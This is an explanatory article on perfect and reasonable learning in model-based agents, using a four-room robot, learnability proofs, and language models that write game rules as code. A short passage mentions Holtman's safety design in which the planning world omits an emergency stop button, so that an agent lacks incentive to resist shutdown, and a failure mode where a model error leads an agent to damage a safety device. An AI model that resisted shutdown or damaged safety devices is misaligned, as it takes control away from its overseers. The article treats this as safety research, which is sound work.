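# Perfect and reasonable learning in models of agents

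## Agents, environments and the transition function

Perfect learning and reasonable learning are two standards for judging what an agent has learned about the world it acts in. To plan, an agent must predict what each of its actions will do, and it usually has to learn this from experience. A perfect learner ends up with exactly the rule that the world follows, while a reasonable learner ends up with something close enough to that rule, under some definition of "close enough". Holtman (2021) introduced both names in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, while designing safety mechanisms for hypothetical future AI systems that could match or exceed humans in general problem solving. The underlying ideas are older and come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn to collect reward by acting. They also apply to much simpler agents,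 such as a toy robot in four rooms.

### States, actions and S

In this setting, an agent is an autonomous system that uses sensors and actuators to pursue a goal. Its environment is everything it acts on and observes. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The transition function S(s′, s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Many textbooks write this as p(s′ | s, a). For any fixed s and a, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1.

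S takes only the current state s and the current action as inputs, so earlier events matter only if s reflects them. This is the Markov property. It is less restrictive than it sounds because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a designer can always include more of the history in the state. For example, if a floor gets more slippery each time a robot crosses it, the state should include the number of crossings as well as the robot's position.

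Holtman counts the physical sensors and actuators as part of the environment, so the agent is only a compute core that receives sensor signals and sends command signals. If a robot's worn wheels slip, the slipping belongs to S, and the robot has to learn about its wheels in the same way that it learns about doors.

### Two rings of rooms

For example, a robot might be in a building with four rooms that form a ring, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise. The robot has two actions, "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". Four states and two actions make eight state-action pairs, and S must be defined for all eight.

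The building comes in two versions. In the plain ring every move succeeds. In the slippery ring a move fails with probability 0.2, and when it fails the robot stays where it is. Here are some of the entries of S:

| Entry | Plain ring | Slippery ring |
|---|---|---|
| S(2, 1, clockwise) | 1 | 0.8 |
| S(1, 1, clockwise) | 0 | 0.2 |
| S(3, 1, clockwise) | 0 | 0 |
| S(4, 1, anticlockwise) | 1 | 0.8 |
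| S(1, 1, anticlockwise) | 0 | 0.2 |
| S(1, 4, clockwise) | 1 | 0.8 |
| S(4, 4, clockwise) | 0 | 0.2 |

The full table has 32 entries, since each of the eight pairs has an entry for each of the four rooms. In the plain ring, eight entries are 1 and the rest are 0. In the slippery ring, eight are 0.8, eight are 0.2, and sixteen are 0.

A lookup table like this is possible whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Most environments of practical interest are too large for one, so engineers have to represent the transitions with something like a neural network. The ring is also unusually simple because the robot can always tell which room it is in. A robot in a real maze may see only a door, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes that a single image of a door could fit many locations, each of which may call for a different action.

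### Reward, discounting and value

A reward function R gives the robot a reason to move by assigning a number to each transition. Suppose room 4 has a charger. The robot earns a reward of 1 the first time it arrives there and 0 for every other move.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximize its return, which is the first reward plus γ times the second plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, reaching the charger is worth 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the process ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 suits a robot that is expected to run for about ten steps.

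States, actions, S, a starting state, R and γ make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of decisions made one after another. The MDP describes the problem the agent faces, and a policy is a rule that picks the agent's action in each state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected return from starting there and following the policy.

In the plain ring, a robot that starts in room 1 and always goes anticlockwise gets a value of 1, because the charger is next door. Always going clockwise takes three moves and has a value of 0.81. For the slippery ring, let v be the value of going anticlockwise from room 1. With probability 0.8 the robot reaches the charger and collects 1. With probability 0.2 it is still in room 1 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × v. So v = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, which gives v = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. The same calculation over three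 moves gives about 0.75 for going clockwise. Regret is the gap between the best value available and the value the agent gets, so an agent that went clockwise would have a regret of about 0.23.

### From the record to a learned model

These calculations all used S. An agent that has S and R in a table can find a best policy with standard methods called dynamic programming. But usually the agent doesn't have S and must rely on what it has seen.

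The observational record is the list of transitions the agent has seen, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If a robot in the slippery ring tries to leave room 1 clockwise, fails, and then succeeds on a second try, it adds (1, clockwise, 1) and (1, clockwise, 2) to the record. The record may start with a long list of observations from earlier training, in the same environment or in a simulator.

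The learning system turns the record into a learned model L, which takes the same three arguments as S and is the agent's current estimate of it. Holtman writes this as L = 𝓛(o), where o is the record and 𝓛 is the learning procedure. He leaves 𝓛 almost entirely unspecified so that it can stand for both existing methods and future ones. The simplest procedure for the ring is to count. If the robot has tried "clockwise" in room 1 ten times and reached room 2 seven times, then L(2, 1, clockwise) = 0.7, which differs by chance from the true probability of 0.8.

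Counting gives no estimate for a state-action pair that the robot has never tried, so the term "learning system" also covers how the agent explores. Commonly, the agent takes a random action with some small probability X at each step and otherwise follows its plan. Random actions sacrifice some performance, but they add pairs to the record that the plan would have left out.

### The learning world and the planning world

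Holtman separates the rules S and L by describing an agent with two worlds. The learning world is the one the agent is really in, where S determines the effects of its actions and the record grows. The planning world is a model built by the compute core, and nothing that happens in it moves the robot. It starts from the agent's present state, its transitions follow L, and it contains the reward function and the discount factor.

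One step of the agent's life then goes as follows:

1. The agent observes its state s in the learning world.
2. The learning system computes L from the record so far.
3. The compute core sets up a planning world that begins in s and runs on L.
4. A planner, which is any procedure that computes a policy from a model, looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the planning world.
5. The agent performs, in the learning world, the action which that policy picks for s.
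6. The environment responds according to S, and the new transition goes into the record.

The process then repeats with a new planning world. The agent's policy therefore depends on the record as well as the state. The same robot in the same room may turn left on Monday and right on Friday, because by Friday it has a different L. An ordinary MDP policy takes only the state as input, so the learning isn't visible in it.

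Agents of this type are "model-based", unlike "model-free" agents, which learn how to act without building an L to plan with. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the model-based approach into two main steps, learning a model of the dynamics and then combining planning with learning. Combining them raises practical questions, such as how to divide effort between planning and collecting real data.

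Holtman had a particular reason for drawing two worlds where others draw one. He wanted agents whose planning world differs from the learning world on purpose. In one of his designs the planning world leaves out the effect of an emergency stop button, so that the agent has no direct incentive to stop people from pressing it. The present question arises already with his plainest design, the "factual planning agent", whose planning world is supposed to match the learning world as well as the learning system allows. For that agent, any gap between L and S is simply an error. (If L equalled S from the beginning, and the planner were exact, the factual planning agent would follow the optimal policy of the MDP.)

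The planner can also be imperfect. In a large environment, computing the best policy exactly is usually intractable even with a flawless model, so real systems use an approximately optimal one. The ring has only four rooms, so we can plan exactly by hand, and any failure there comes from L.

### When an entry of L is wrong

In the plain ring with a correct L, the planner can work backwards from the charger. Rooms 1 and 3 are each one move away, so each has value 1. The best action is "anticlockwise" in room 1 and "clockwise" in room 3. Room 2 is two moves away in either direction, so its value is 0.9 and the two directions tie. The planner breaks the tie by a fixed rule.

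Now suppose that L has one pair wrong. In L, going anticlockwise from room 1 leaves the robot in room 1. The probabilities for a pair must add up to 1, so an error in one means an error in at least one other. Here L(4, 1, anticlockwise) has dropped from 1 to 0 and L(1, 1, anticlockwise) has risen from 0 to 1. In this planning world the best route from room 1 is clockwise, with a value of 0.81, so the robot walks through three rooms to reach a charger that was next door. Every move on the way turns out just as L predicted, so the record never includes the one observation that would correct L, and the robot loses 0.19 on every such trip for as long as it doesn't explore.

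An optimistic error tends to be shorter-lived. If a clockwise move from room 2 leads directly to room 4 in L, a robot in room 2 will try it at once, end up in room 3, and have a counterexample in its record after one move.

Whether an error in L does harm can depend on where the charger is. Suppose L again includes a locked door that isn't there, this time anticlockwise from room 3. When the charger is in room 4, no sensible route to it uses that move, so the robot behaves perfectly. If somebody moves the charger to room 2, the robot in room 3 will take the long way round, so L is no longer good enough, although neither L nor S has changed.

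The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. In the slippery ring, suppose L gives 0.7 instead of 0.8 for the anticlockwise move from room 1 to room 4, and everything else is right. The planner then computes a value of 0.96 for that route instead of 0.98, but picks the same action as before. The clockwise route is worth 0.75, so the planner switches to it only if the modelled chance of success falls below about 0.23. In room 2, the two directions are exactly equal in value, so the slightest error can change the choice without reducing the value the agent can expect.

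In the ring, the worst of these mistakes wastes two moves. The consequences can be much worse elsewhere. Holtman lists, among the failure modes of his own safety designs, the case where an error in L means that the best action in the planning world damages a safety device in the real one.

A perfect learner's L equals S, so none of this can happen. A reasonable learner has an L that only approximates S. The robot with the imaginary locked door has an L that is correct for seven of the eight pairs, yet it goes the wrong way every time it sets out from room 1. We therefore need to specify how close L must be to S and how to measure that closeness.

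## Perfect learning: recovering the transition function exactly

The strictest answer is to allow no difference at all. Holtman calls a learning system 𝓛 a perfect learner if there is a time t_p such that

for all t ≥ t_p: P(𝓛(O_t) = S) = 1.

O_t is the observational record after t steps. It is a random variable because two robots with the same program in the same building can end up with different records. A move may fail for only one of them, or they may explore at random. 𝓛(O_t) is the model that the learning system computes from that record. It equals S only if every entry matches. In the ring of four rooms, that means all 32 entries, including those for moves the robot has no reason to make. "P(…) = 1" means that the runs in which the learned model differs from S have a total probability of zero. The equality also has to hold at every step from t_p on, so a learner that reaches S and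 then abandons it after an unlucky observation doesn't qualify.

Since t_p comes first in the formula, the same t_p has to work for every run, however unlucky the robot is. It can be as large as we like, and the agent doesn't need to know it.

Holtman describes perfect learning as trivially possible in some simple toy worlds and generally impossible in complex real ones. Theorists assume it anyway so that they can study what an agent does with its goals without also having to model how its predictions go wrong. If L = S from the first step, the record doesn't affect what Holtman's planning agent does, and its policy is the optimal policy of standard MDP theory.

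### Why the definition needs a class of environments

Suppose an engineer types the 32 entries of the plain ring into a program, and 𝓛 returns that table whatever the record contains. This 𝓛 is a perfect learner with t_p = 0 in the plain ring, but it is wrong forever in the slippery ring. It has learned nothing in either building. It 

satisfies Holtman's formula in the plain ring because the formula involves only one S, and the constant function happens to output that S.

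To exclude this case, we can call a learner perfect for a class of environments if it meets the definition for every S in the class. A constant function then fails if the class has more than one member. The formal study of language learning follows the same convention. For example, *Formal vs Natural part3*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, treats learnability as a property of a whole class of languages. Choosing the class also introduces prior knowledge, since everything below assumes that the true S belongs to it (realizability).

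### Eight moves in the plain ring

Suppose the robot knows that moves never fail at random, but doesn't know where any of them leads. Each of the eight state-action pairs could lead to any of four rooms, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 possible tables. The robot starts in room 1 and makes four clockwise moves, through rooms 2, 3 and 4 and back to 1. It then makes four anticlockwise moves, through 4, 3 and 2 and back to 1, and has now tried every pair once. Each new pair cuts the number of tables that fit the record by a factor of four, so 16,384 are left after one move, 256 after four, and 1 after eight. A learner that outputs the remaining table has L = S from then on, so t_p = 8.

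This fixed sequence works because the building is a ring. In 4,096 of the 65,536 tables, both moves from room 1 lead back to room 1. A robot that starts there never sees another room, and its record is the same in all 4,096 buildings, so no learner can be perfect for the full class, even without noise.

If we keep only the tables in which the robot can get from every room to every other, a learner can be perfect for all of them by using a simple exploration rule. If the robot's current room has an untried action, the robot takes it. Otherwise it walks, by moves it already knows, to the nearest room that has one. The walk takes at most three moves and the new action takes one more, so the robot tries all eight room-action pairs within 32 moves. This result depends on coverage, meaning that the record contains every action in every state.

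Random exploration gives a weaker result. Suppose the robot chooses each move by tossing a fair coin. The chance that its first t moves all go in the same direction is 2 in 2^t, which is about 1 in 524,000 for 20 moves and is never zero. A robot that has only gone clockwise has no information about the four anticlockwise pairs, so 256 tables still fit its record, and L can equal only one of them. If S is any of the other 255, P(L = S) is below 1 after t moves. This is true for every t, so random exploration can give a fixed t_p for at most one of the 256 tables.

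Still, the robot will eventually try every pair with probability 1, and from then on L = S. The time when this happens varies from run to run. Holtman writes that random exploration ensures that the record will "eventually represent the entire dynamics" of the environment. This is correct but weaker than his own definition of a perfect learner, which requires a single time after which L = S in all runs.

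### Two noisy environments that share their records

Noise creates a harder problem, which no exploration rule can solve. Let S₁ and S₂ be two different transition functions, and suppose that for every t, some record of length t has positive probability under both. Then no learning system is perfect for both.

To prove this, suppose 𝓛 is perfect for both, with time t₁ for S₁ and t₂ for S₂, and let t be the later of the two. Let o be a record of length t that can occur in both environments. In the first environment, 𝓛 outputs S₁ with probability 1 at time t, so it must output S₁ on every record that has positive probability there, including o. By the same reasoning in the second environment, it must output S₂ on o. But 𝓛(o) is one function, and S₁ and S₂ are different, so 𝓛 can't be perfect for both. The argument still works if 𝓛 uses random numbers, because 𝓛(o) can't equal S₁ with probability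 1 and also equal S₂ with probability 1.

In the slippery ring, moves fail with probability 0.2. In a second building, they fail with probability 0.3. The robot's choices depend only on its record, so the same record leads to the same choice probabilities in both. Every sequence of successes and failures is also possible in both. For instance, seven successes in ten tries has a probability of about 0.20 in the first building and 0.27 in the second. So no learner is perfect for these two buildings, however much memory and computing power it has, even if it knows in advance that they are the only candidates.

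In practice the robot could tell the buildings apart quite well. If it counts the failures in a thousand tries and picks the closer of the two rates, it is wrong in less than 0.1% of runs. The robot would meet a standard with a confidence level, which permits a small probability of error, but it doesn't meet Holtman's standard of "probability 1".

The same problem arises for the plain ring once the slippery ring is in the class. No number of successful moves proves that the robot is in the plain ring, although a single failed move proves that it isn't. Eight successes in a row have a probability of about 0.17 in the slippery ring. The learner with t_p = 8 relied on the assumption that moves never fail at random.

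Overlap between the records prevents perfect learning, but some noisy environments produce records that don't overlap. Suppose that a clockwise move from room 1 leads to room 2 or 3 with equal probability in one building, and to room 1 or 4 with equal probability in another. If these are the only two candidates, one such move identifies the building, and the learner then knows the probabilities exactly without having estimated any. Cases like this require a very restricted class of candidates, because the records overlap if the failure rate can vary at all.

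### More probabilities than records

Removing the deadline doesn't make exact learning possible for the usual classes of noisy environments, because they contain too many candidate transition functions.

At each step the robot in the ring adds one of two actions and one of four next rooms to its record, so there are at most 8^t records of length t from a given starting room. Since this number is finite for every t, we can put all finite records in one numbered list, shortest first. 𝓛 turns each record into one model, so the models it can output also fit in a numbered list, which means they are countable. But a failure rate can be any real number between 0 and 1, and no numbered list contains all of those. So for any 𝓛, there are failure rates that it never outputs, whatever the robot observes.

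This is true of nearly all failure rates. A countable set of points has a total length of zero, so a failure rate drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 will, with probability 1, be one that 𝓛 can't output. The counting learner, for example, outputs only ratios of whole numbers, so if moves fail with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), its estimate is wrong at every step.

*Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that learners are algorithms. There are only countably many algorithms, so a learner can represent only countably many hypotheses, and most real-valued parameters have no representation. The argument from records also applies to learners that aren't algorithms.

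### Identification without a deadline

If the class of environments is small enough, a learner can succeed without a deadline. E. Mark Gold introduced this idea in a 1964 technical report, *Language Identification in the Limit*, and published a journal article with the same title in 1967. In Gold's setting, a learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many guesses, it settles on the right one and never changes it. It doesn't have to be able to tell when this has happened. Vitányi and Chater compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection without knowing which intersection is last. Gold also defined a stricter version in which the learner must be correct after a number of steps fixed in advance, which is close to what Holtman's t_p requires.

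Gold showed that the result depends on the kind of examples the learner gets. From correct sentences alone, a learner can identify any finite language by always guessing the set of sentences it has seen. But if we add one infinite language that contains all the finite ones, no learner can identify every language in the enlarged class. This is because a learner that guesses too large a language will never see a sentence that refutes the guess. The obstacle disappears if the learner also gets sentences labelled as not belonging to the language.

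The robot is in a similar position. When moves never fail at random, seeing one outcome rules out all the others, so each observation also gives the robot negative examples. When moves can fail at random, the robot may guess that a move sometimes fails when in fact it never does. That guess is too large in Gold's sense, and no number of successes can refute it.

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, from the late 1980s, Dana Angluin studied a learner that can ask questions. A membership query asks whether an item belongs to the unknown set. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current hypothesis is exactly right, and the answer is either "yes" or a counterexample. Such a learner can find the exact answer and know that it has found it. If each counterexample gives a pair that L gets wrong and the room that pair leads to, eight counterexamples and a final "yes" are always enough to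 find the right one of the 65,536 tables. An agent has something like membership queries, because it can try an action and see what happens, but only in its current state. It has nothing like an equivalence query, because no single action tests all of L.

Vitányi and Chater deal with noise directly. They prove that someone who flips a coin forever can, with probability 1, eventually settle on its exact bias and never change their mind, if the bias belongs to a suitable list of candidates. After each flip, the learner picks the earliest candidate on the list that agrees best, by a certain criterion, with the frequencies so far. By the strong law of large numbers, these frequencies approach the true probabilities, so the learner eventually rules out every wrong candidate listed before the true one. They prove the same for ergodic Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only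 on the present one, and the chain is ergodic if, roughly, its long-run averages don't depend on where it started. A robot that picks directions at random in the slippery ring produces such a chain, if we count each room together with the action chosen there as one state.

In the ring, the learner lists the fractions by denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on. After n tries of a move, it picks the first fraction within n^(−1/3) of the observed failure rate. Early on this margin is wide, and the learner picks a wrong fraction such as 0. But the error in the observed rate shrinks faster than the margin, so from some point on the true value, 1/5, always lies within it. The closest of the seven earlier fractions is 1/4, which is 0.05 away. By 20,000 tries the margin is about 0.037, and the learner will almost certainly have settled on 1/5 for good.

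The plain counting learner never settles on exactly 0.2. After 1,000 tries, the chance that exactly 200 have failed is about 3%, and after 1,001 tries the estimate can't be exactly 0.2 because 1,001 isn't divisible by 5. Its estimates do converge to 0.2, meaning they eventually come within any given margin and stay there, which is often all an agent needs. They also converge for every other failure rate, including 1/√2, for which the learner with the list would move from one fraction to another forever.

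Here is how the standards apply to the ring:

| Standard | Plain ring, systematic moves | Plain ring, random moves | Slippery ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = S from a fixed time on (perfect learning) | Yes, if the learner knows that moves never fail at random | No | No, if other failure rates are possible |
| L = S from a time that varies between runs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the failure rate is on the learner's list |
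| L converges to S | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The list has to be one that a computer can generate, or one whose complement a computer can generate. This requirement limits what can be learned. An earlier version of Vitányi and Chater's paper claimed a method for every coin whose bias is a computable number, one that a program can calculate to any precision. There are only countably many such numbers, so the counting argument doesn't rule this out. But *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) proved that no single algorithm works for all of them. Vitányi and Chater corrected their theorem and explain the obstacle: no program can list all the computable probability distributions without also including something that isn't one.

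### Language models that write the rules as code

A board game has exact rules that a programmer can write down, so we can ask whether a learned model reproduces them exactly. Researchers have recently tried this with language models, which read a description of the game and a few sample games, then write a program that computes the legal moves, the next state and whether the game has ended. A planner uses this program, called a code world model, as its L. (The name also refers to language models that predict the step-by-step execution of a program, as in *Debugging code world models* (2026).) The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that these programs compute transitions deterministically, so people can reproduce and formally verify them.

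In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on ten games, including four they invented so that the language model couldn't know them. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules and five sample games. They turned every transition in the samples into automatic checks and sent failed checks back to the model until its program passed them all or the budget ran out. They then scored the programs on 10,000 new transitions from games between random players and competent ones.

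| Game | Checks passed on fresh transitions |
|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, generalized tic-tac-toe, generalized chess | 100% |
| Backgammon | 99.93% |
| Quadranto (invented for the test) | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 99.77% |
| Bargaining | 98.27% |
| Hand of War (invented for the test) | 98.14% |
| Gin rummy | 74.55% |

Some of these games involve dice or shuffled cards, so by the shared-records proof, exact learning should be impossible. The programs get around this by treating chance as an extra player, so that the next state is certain once the dice roll is given. A language model that has read the rules can assign each face a probability of 1/6 without estimating anything, because the rules leave very few possible environments.

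Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure on gin rummy to its scoring. At the end of a round the players go through several steps that depend on each other, and the language model couldn't get them all right in 500 attempts. (The paper's text gives a slightly better test score, 79%.) Against an opponent that planned with the true rules, the agent forfeited 94% of its games by crashing or trying an illegal move. The programs for Bargaining and Hand of War are more instructive. They passed every check on the sample games but got almost 2% of the fresh checks wrong, so a program can agree with the whole record without being equal to S.

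A score of 100% on 10,000 transitions doesn't prove that a program equals the true transition function either, but in a small enough game we can check every reachable state and transition. The single-author preprint *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) does this for a tic-tac-toe program written by a language model. The program matched the true game in all 5,478 reachable states and on all 16,167 transitions. The only differences were in the moves it listed as legal after the game had ended, which a planner never looks up. Trike, a less familiar board game, has more than 3 million reachable states even on a small board, and Aguilar Martín didn't attempt a full check.

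The tic-tac-toe program is effectively perfect by Holtman's definition. However, Aguilar Martín thinks the language model is almost certainly recalling the rules of well-known games rather than inferring them from the samples. If so, it resembles the engineer's constant function, which was correct before it received any record. Results without the rules text support this reading. Programs for a larger version of tic-tac-toe passed the test on sampled games in two of five attempts, and programs for Trike and an unfamiliar 5×5 chess variant passed in none.

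Even when given the rules, a model has to be capable enough to write a correct program. In five attempts at the chess variant, a small OpenAI model produced four programs that passed, and a still smaller one produced none. Extra training can help small models. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio (2026) found that it made a model with 3 billion parameters better at writing valid game programs.

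Aguilar Martín also withheld a single rule from the rules text for a version of the chess variant. Under this rule, a game that reaches 100 moves goes to the player with more pieces. The rule decides only about 2.5% of random games, so a sample of 40 random games has a probability of about 0.36 of including none that it decided. Nine of 20 programs passed the test on their samples, but no program passed in the ten attempts where the sample included a game decided by the rule. Aguilar Martín proves that a sample without such a game gives no evidence for or against the rule, because its transitions are the same with or without the rule. The shared-records argument therefore also applies when the rules have no noise.

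More surprisingly, two language models failed to write the missing rule into their programs even when the record contained 54 real transitions that showed it at work. Aguilar Martín gave them 12 rounds of correction, but both got stuck at 95.9% of the transitions. Each model had only one attempt, and both came from the same OpenAI family, so another system might do better. But when given the complete rules text, the smaller model wrote a program that passed at the first attempt.

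## What exact recovery assumes, and why complex environments break the assumptions

The board games that language models reproduced exactly are small, and their rules never change. A robot that learns S from its own record needs conditions at least as favourable. The argument that it will end up with L = S has six premises:

1. The true S is among the models that the learning system can produce (realizability).
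2. The agent observes the full state.
3. The record covers every action in every state.
4. S doesn't change.
5. The agent has time to collect enough data.
6. The agent has enough memory and computing power to store the model and use it.

If all six hold and moves never fail at random, the learner can eventually rule out every candidate except S. (With random failures, it can usually only converge to S or identify it with no limit on how long that takes.) Theorists routinely make such assumptions. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents in very general environments, Leike (2016) lists four that are typical of reinforcement learning and keeps only the last: the agent needs no memory to act optimally, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can recover from any mistake, and the environment is computable.

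### Realizability

Under realizability, the learner starts with a set of candidates that includes the right one, so it only has to eliminate the wrong ones.

Suppose instead that the robot's designer assumed a single failure rate for all eight moves in the ring, when clockwise moves fail with probability 0.1 and anticlockwise moves with probability 0.3. If the robot moves in both directions equally often, its estimate approaches 0.2, which is wrong for every move. If it moves clockwise nine times out of ten, the estimate approaches 0.12. So L converges to something other than S, and its limit depends on how often the robot moves in each direction.

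L may also never converge. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate a probability and updates them after each observation. Suppose moves fail half the time, but the learner considers only the failure rates 1/3 and 2/3. Each failure doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each success halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the number of failures minus the number of successes. This difference is a random walk that, with probability 1, reaches every whole number infinitely often. Whenever it reaches 10, the learner is more than 99.9% sure that the rate is 2/3, and whenever it reaches −10, the learner is just as sure that the rate is 1/3.

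*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own world, lists this kind of oscillation among the things that can go wrong without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages, and mistakes about what causes what. Even without realizability, if we score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the learner's total score never falls behind any candidate's by more than log(1/w), where w is the candidate's starting probability. With two equally likely candidates, that is at most one bit in total. The learner therefore predicts about as well as the best candidate on its list, even if that candidate is wrong.

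The usual fix is to give the learner a longer list of candidate environments. Leike's list includes every environment that a computer could simulate, which makes realizability a fairly weak assumption. But a longer list requires more data to tell the candidates apart and far more computation to keep track of them.

### Full observation

Exact recovery also requires that each entry in the record shows the actual state. Suppose the robot's camera detects only the colour of a room, rooms 1 and 3 are red, rooms 2 and 4 are blue, and the charger is off. In the plain ring, every move changes the colour. The same would be true in a ring of two or six rooms, so the robot could drive around forever without learning how many rooms there are. The models of these three rings are observationally equivalent, meaning that for every sequence of actions, they assign the same probabilities to everything the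 robot might observe.

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this problem in general. They call the complete set of these probabilities the agent's interface, and show that many different world models can generate the same interface. This helps with their aim of building efficient simulated environments for testing AI agents, because they can choose among the models. But it limits a learner that is supposed to recover S, because no record can distinguish between equivalent models.

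This makes no difference to the robot as long as its interface stays the same. But suppose somebody switches on the charger in room 4. In the two-room model, the charger is in the blue room, and a robot in the red room can reach it in one move in either direction. In the real building, a robot in room 1 can reach it in one move only by going anticlockwise. The choice between the models now matters, but the old record doesn't help in making it.

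One repair is to look for the smallest model that makes the right predictions instead of trying to recover S. We can merge two states if they give the same probabilities of observations and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. This is called bisimulation, and here it merges room 1 with room 3 and room 2 with room 4. In general, though, merging can end in different models depending on which one we start from. Another method groups histories that lead to the same predictions for every future course of action. These groups are the states of a model called the ε-transducer. Rosas and colleagues prove that any world model whose states contain only information from the past reduces to the ε-transducer through bisimulation. The ε-transducer is therefore the smallest model of that type, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

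So the robot may have something definite to learn even when it can't recover S. But the states of the ε-transducer describe what the robot can predict, which may be quite different from what is in the building. Alternatively, the designer can put the robot's whole history into the state. This always allows correct predictions in principle, but then the robot never visits the same state twice, so it can't estimate anything by counting.

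### Coverage and traps

To cover every action in every state, the robot has to be able to get back to where it was. Suppose there is a cellar under the ring, and a robot that falls into it can't get out. If two of the eight moves lead to the cellar, no robot can observe both, because the first one it tries ends its exploration of the ring. It can't recover S unless it already knows something that connects the two moves.

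A trap is a set of states that an agent can enter but not leave. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of reinforcement learning avoids traps by studying only ergodic MDPs. In these, a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This describes many video games well. Leike notes that an agent that loses an Atari game can play again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may not be able to learn from the mistake.

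Partial repairs include exploring in a simulator, copying an expert, asking for help in unfamiliar situations, and taking only actions the agent can probably reverse. However, a simulator is a model of the environment, so somebody must already have learned the dangerous parts of S. An agent that takes only reversible actions never observes what irreversible ones do, so their entries in L remain guesses. It also needs to recognize reversible actions before trying them, which requires partial knowledge of S.

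### A transition function that stays the same

Old observations are good evidence about the present only if S is the same as before. If S changes according to a rule, the designer can add the cause of the change to the state. For the floor that gets more slippery each time the robot crosses it, that cause is the number of crossings. But this number only goes up, so the robot never returns to an earlier state, and it loses coverage.

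If the change is unpredictable, for instance because people keep moving the furniture, the learner can discard old observations, though this limits its accuracy. A learner that uses only the last 100 tries of a move can track a failure rate that drifts slowly. But if the rate stays at 0.2, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.04, however long the robot runs.

The case where the environment reacts to the model is harder to fix. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong. Every possible map is then inaccurate, and more data won't help.

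Players who try to predict each other can get into the same situation. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who predicts the opponent's move can beat it, but two players can't both do this. The standard answer in game theory is that both should choose each move with probability 1/3. Each can then correctly model the other's moves as random. Leike extends this idea to agents that start without knowing how the others play. He constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian agents that consider the whole class. He then shows that certain learning agents come close to equilibrium play in any unknown computable environment they share. He describes these results as purely theoretical. They depend on a hypothetical "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what programs will do and randomizes where a definite answer would cause a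 paradox.

### Enough data

An environment can be fixed, fully visible and free of traps and still be too large for an agent to try every action in every state. Suppose forty yes/no features describe the state, such as whether each of forty doors is open. That gives 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12, states, and with ten actions in each, about 1.1 × 10^13 state-action pairs. At a thousand trials a second, trying each pair once would take about 350 years.

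Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the agent can jump straight to any state it hasn't tried. It also assumes that one trial per pair is enough, which isn't true if outcomes are random. A million agents that pooled their records could finish in about three hours. But every extra feature doubles the number of states, so with sixty features they would again need over 350 years.

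Most environments have structure that makes most of these trials unnecessary. For example, opening one door rarely affects the other 39. Suppose that under each action, the next value of each feature depends on the present values of only three features, and that the agent knows which three. Three yes/no features have eight possible combinations, so S fits into 40 × 10 × 8 = 3,200 entries. Each trial fills in up to 40 of them, one for each feature. If nothing happens at random and the agent tries each action in 100 randomly chosen states, the chance that it misses even one entry is about 0.5%. This takes 1,000 trials, which last one second instead of 350 years.

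The agent doesn't need to know which three features matter. There are 9,880 ways to choose three features out of forty and 256 possible rules for each choice, so there are at most 2.5 million candidate rules for each feature and action. Any two different rules give different results in at least one state in eight, so each random trial has at least a one-in-eight chance of exposing a given wrong rule. After 200 trials per action, which take about two seconds in total, the chance that any wrong rule still fits every result is below 0.3%.

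All of this depends on the assumption about three features. Suppose one door also unlocks when the other 39 are in one particular arrangement. This affects two states out of 10^12, so the agent will almost certainly never see it, and none of its candidate rules could express it anyway. The agent would be very good at predicting doors without being a perfect learner. (The 100-move rule that Aguilar Martín withheld from the chess variant was a milder case of this.)

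In *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025) obtain a similar saving for systems with continuous states, such as the positions and speeds of a machine. In the simplest version, their learner has m candidate models. It scores each model by how badly that model has predicted the next state so far, then picks one at random, strongly favoring low scores. It follows a policy designed for that model for a fixed number of steps, adding random noise to its actions, and then picks again.

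After N steps, the learner's regret is at most proportional to (ln N + ln m)/Δ, where m is the number of candidates and Δ measures how much they differ. Making the list of candidates a thousand times as long adds only about 7 to ln m. By comparison, Leike cites a regret bound for ergodic MDPs that is proportional to the number of states. Muehlebach and colleagues prove a bound for models with p adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, that grows with the square root of p × N.

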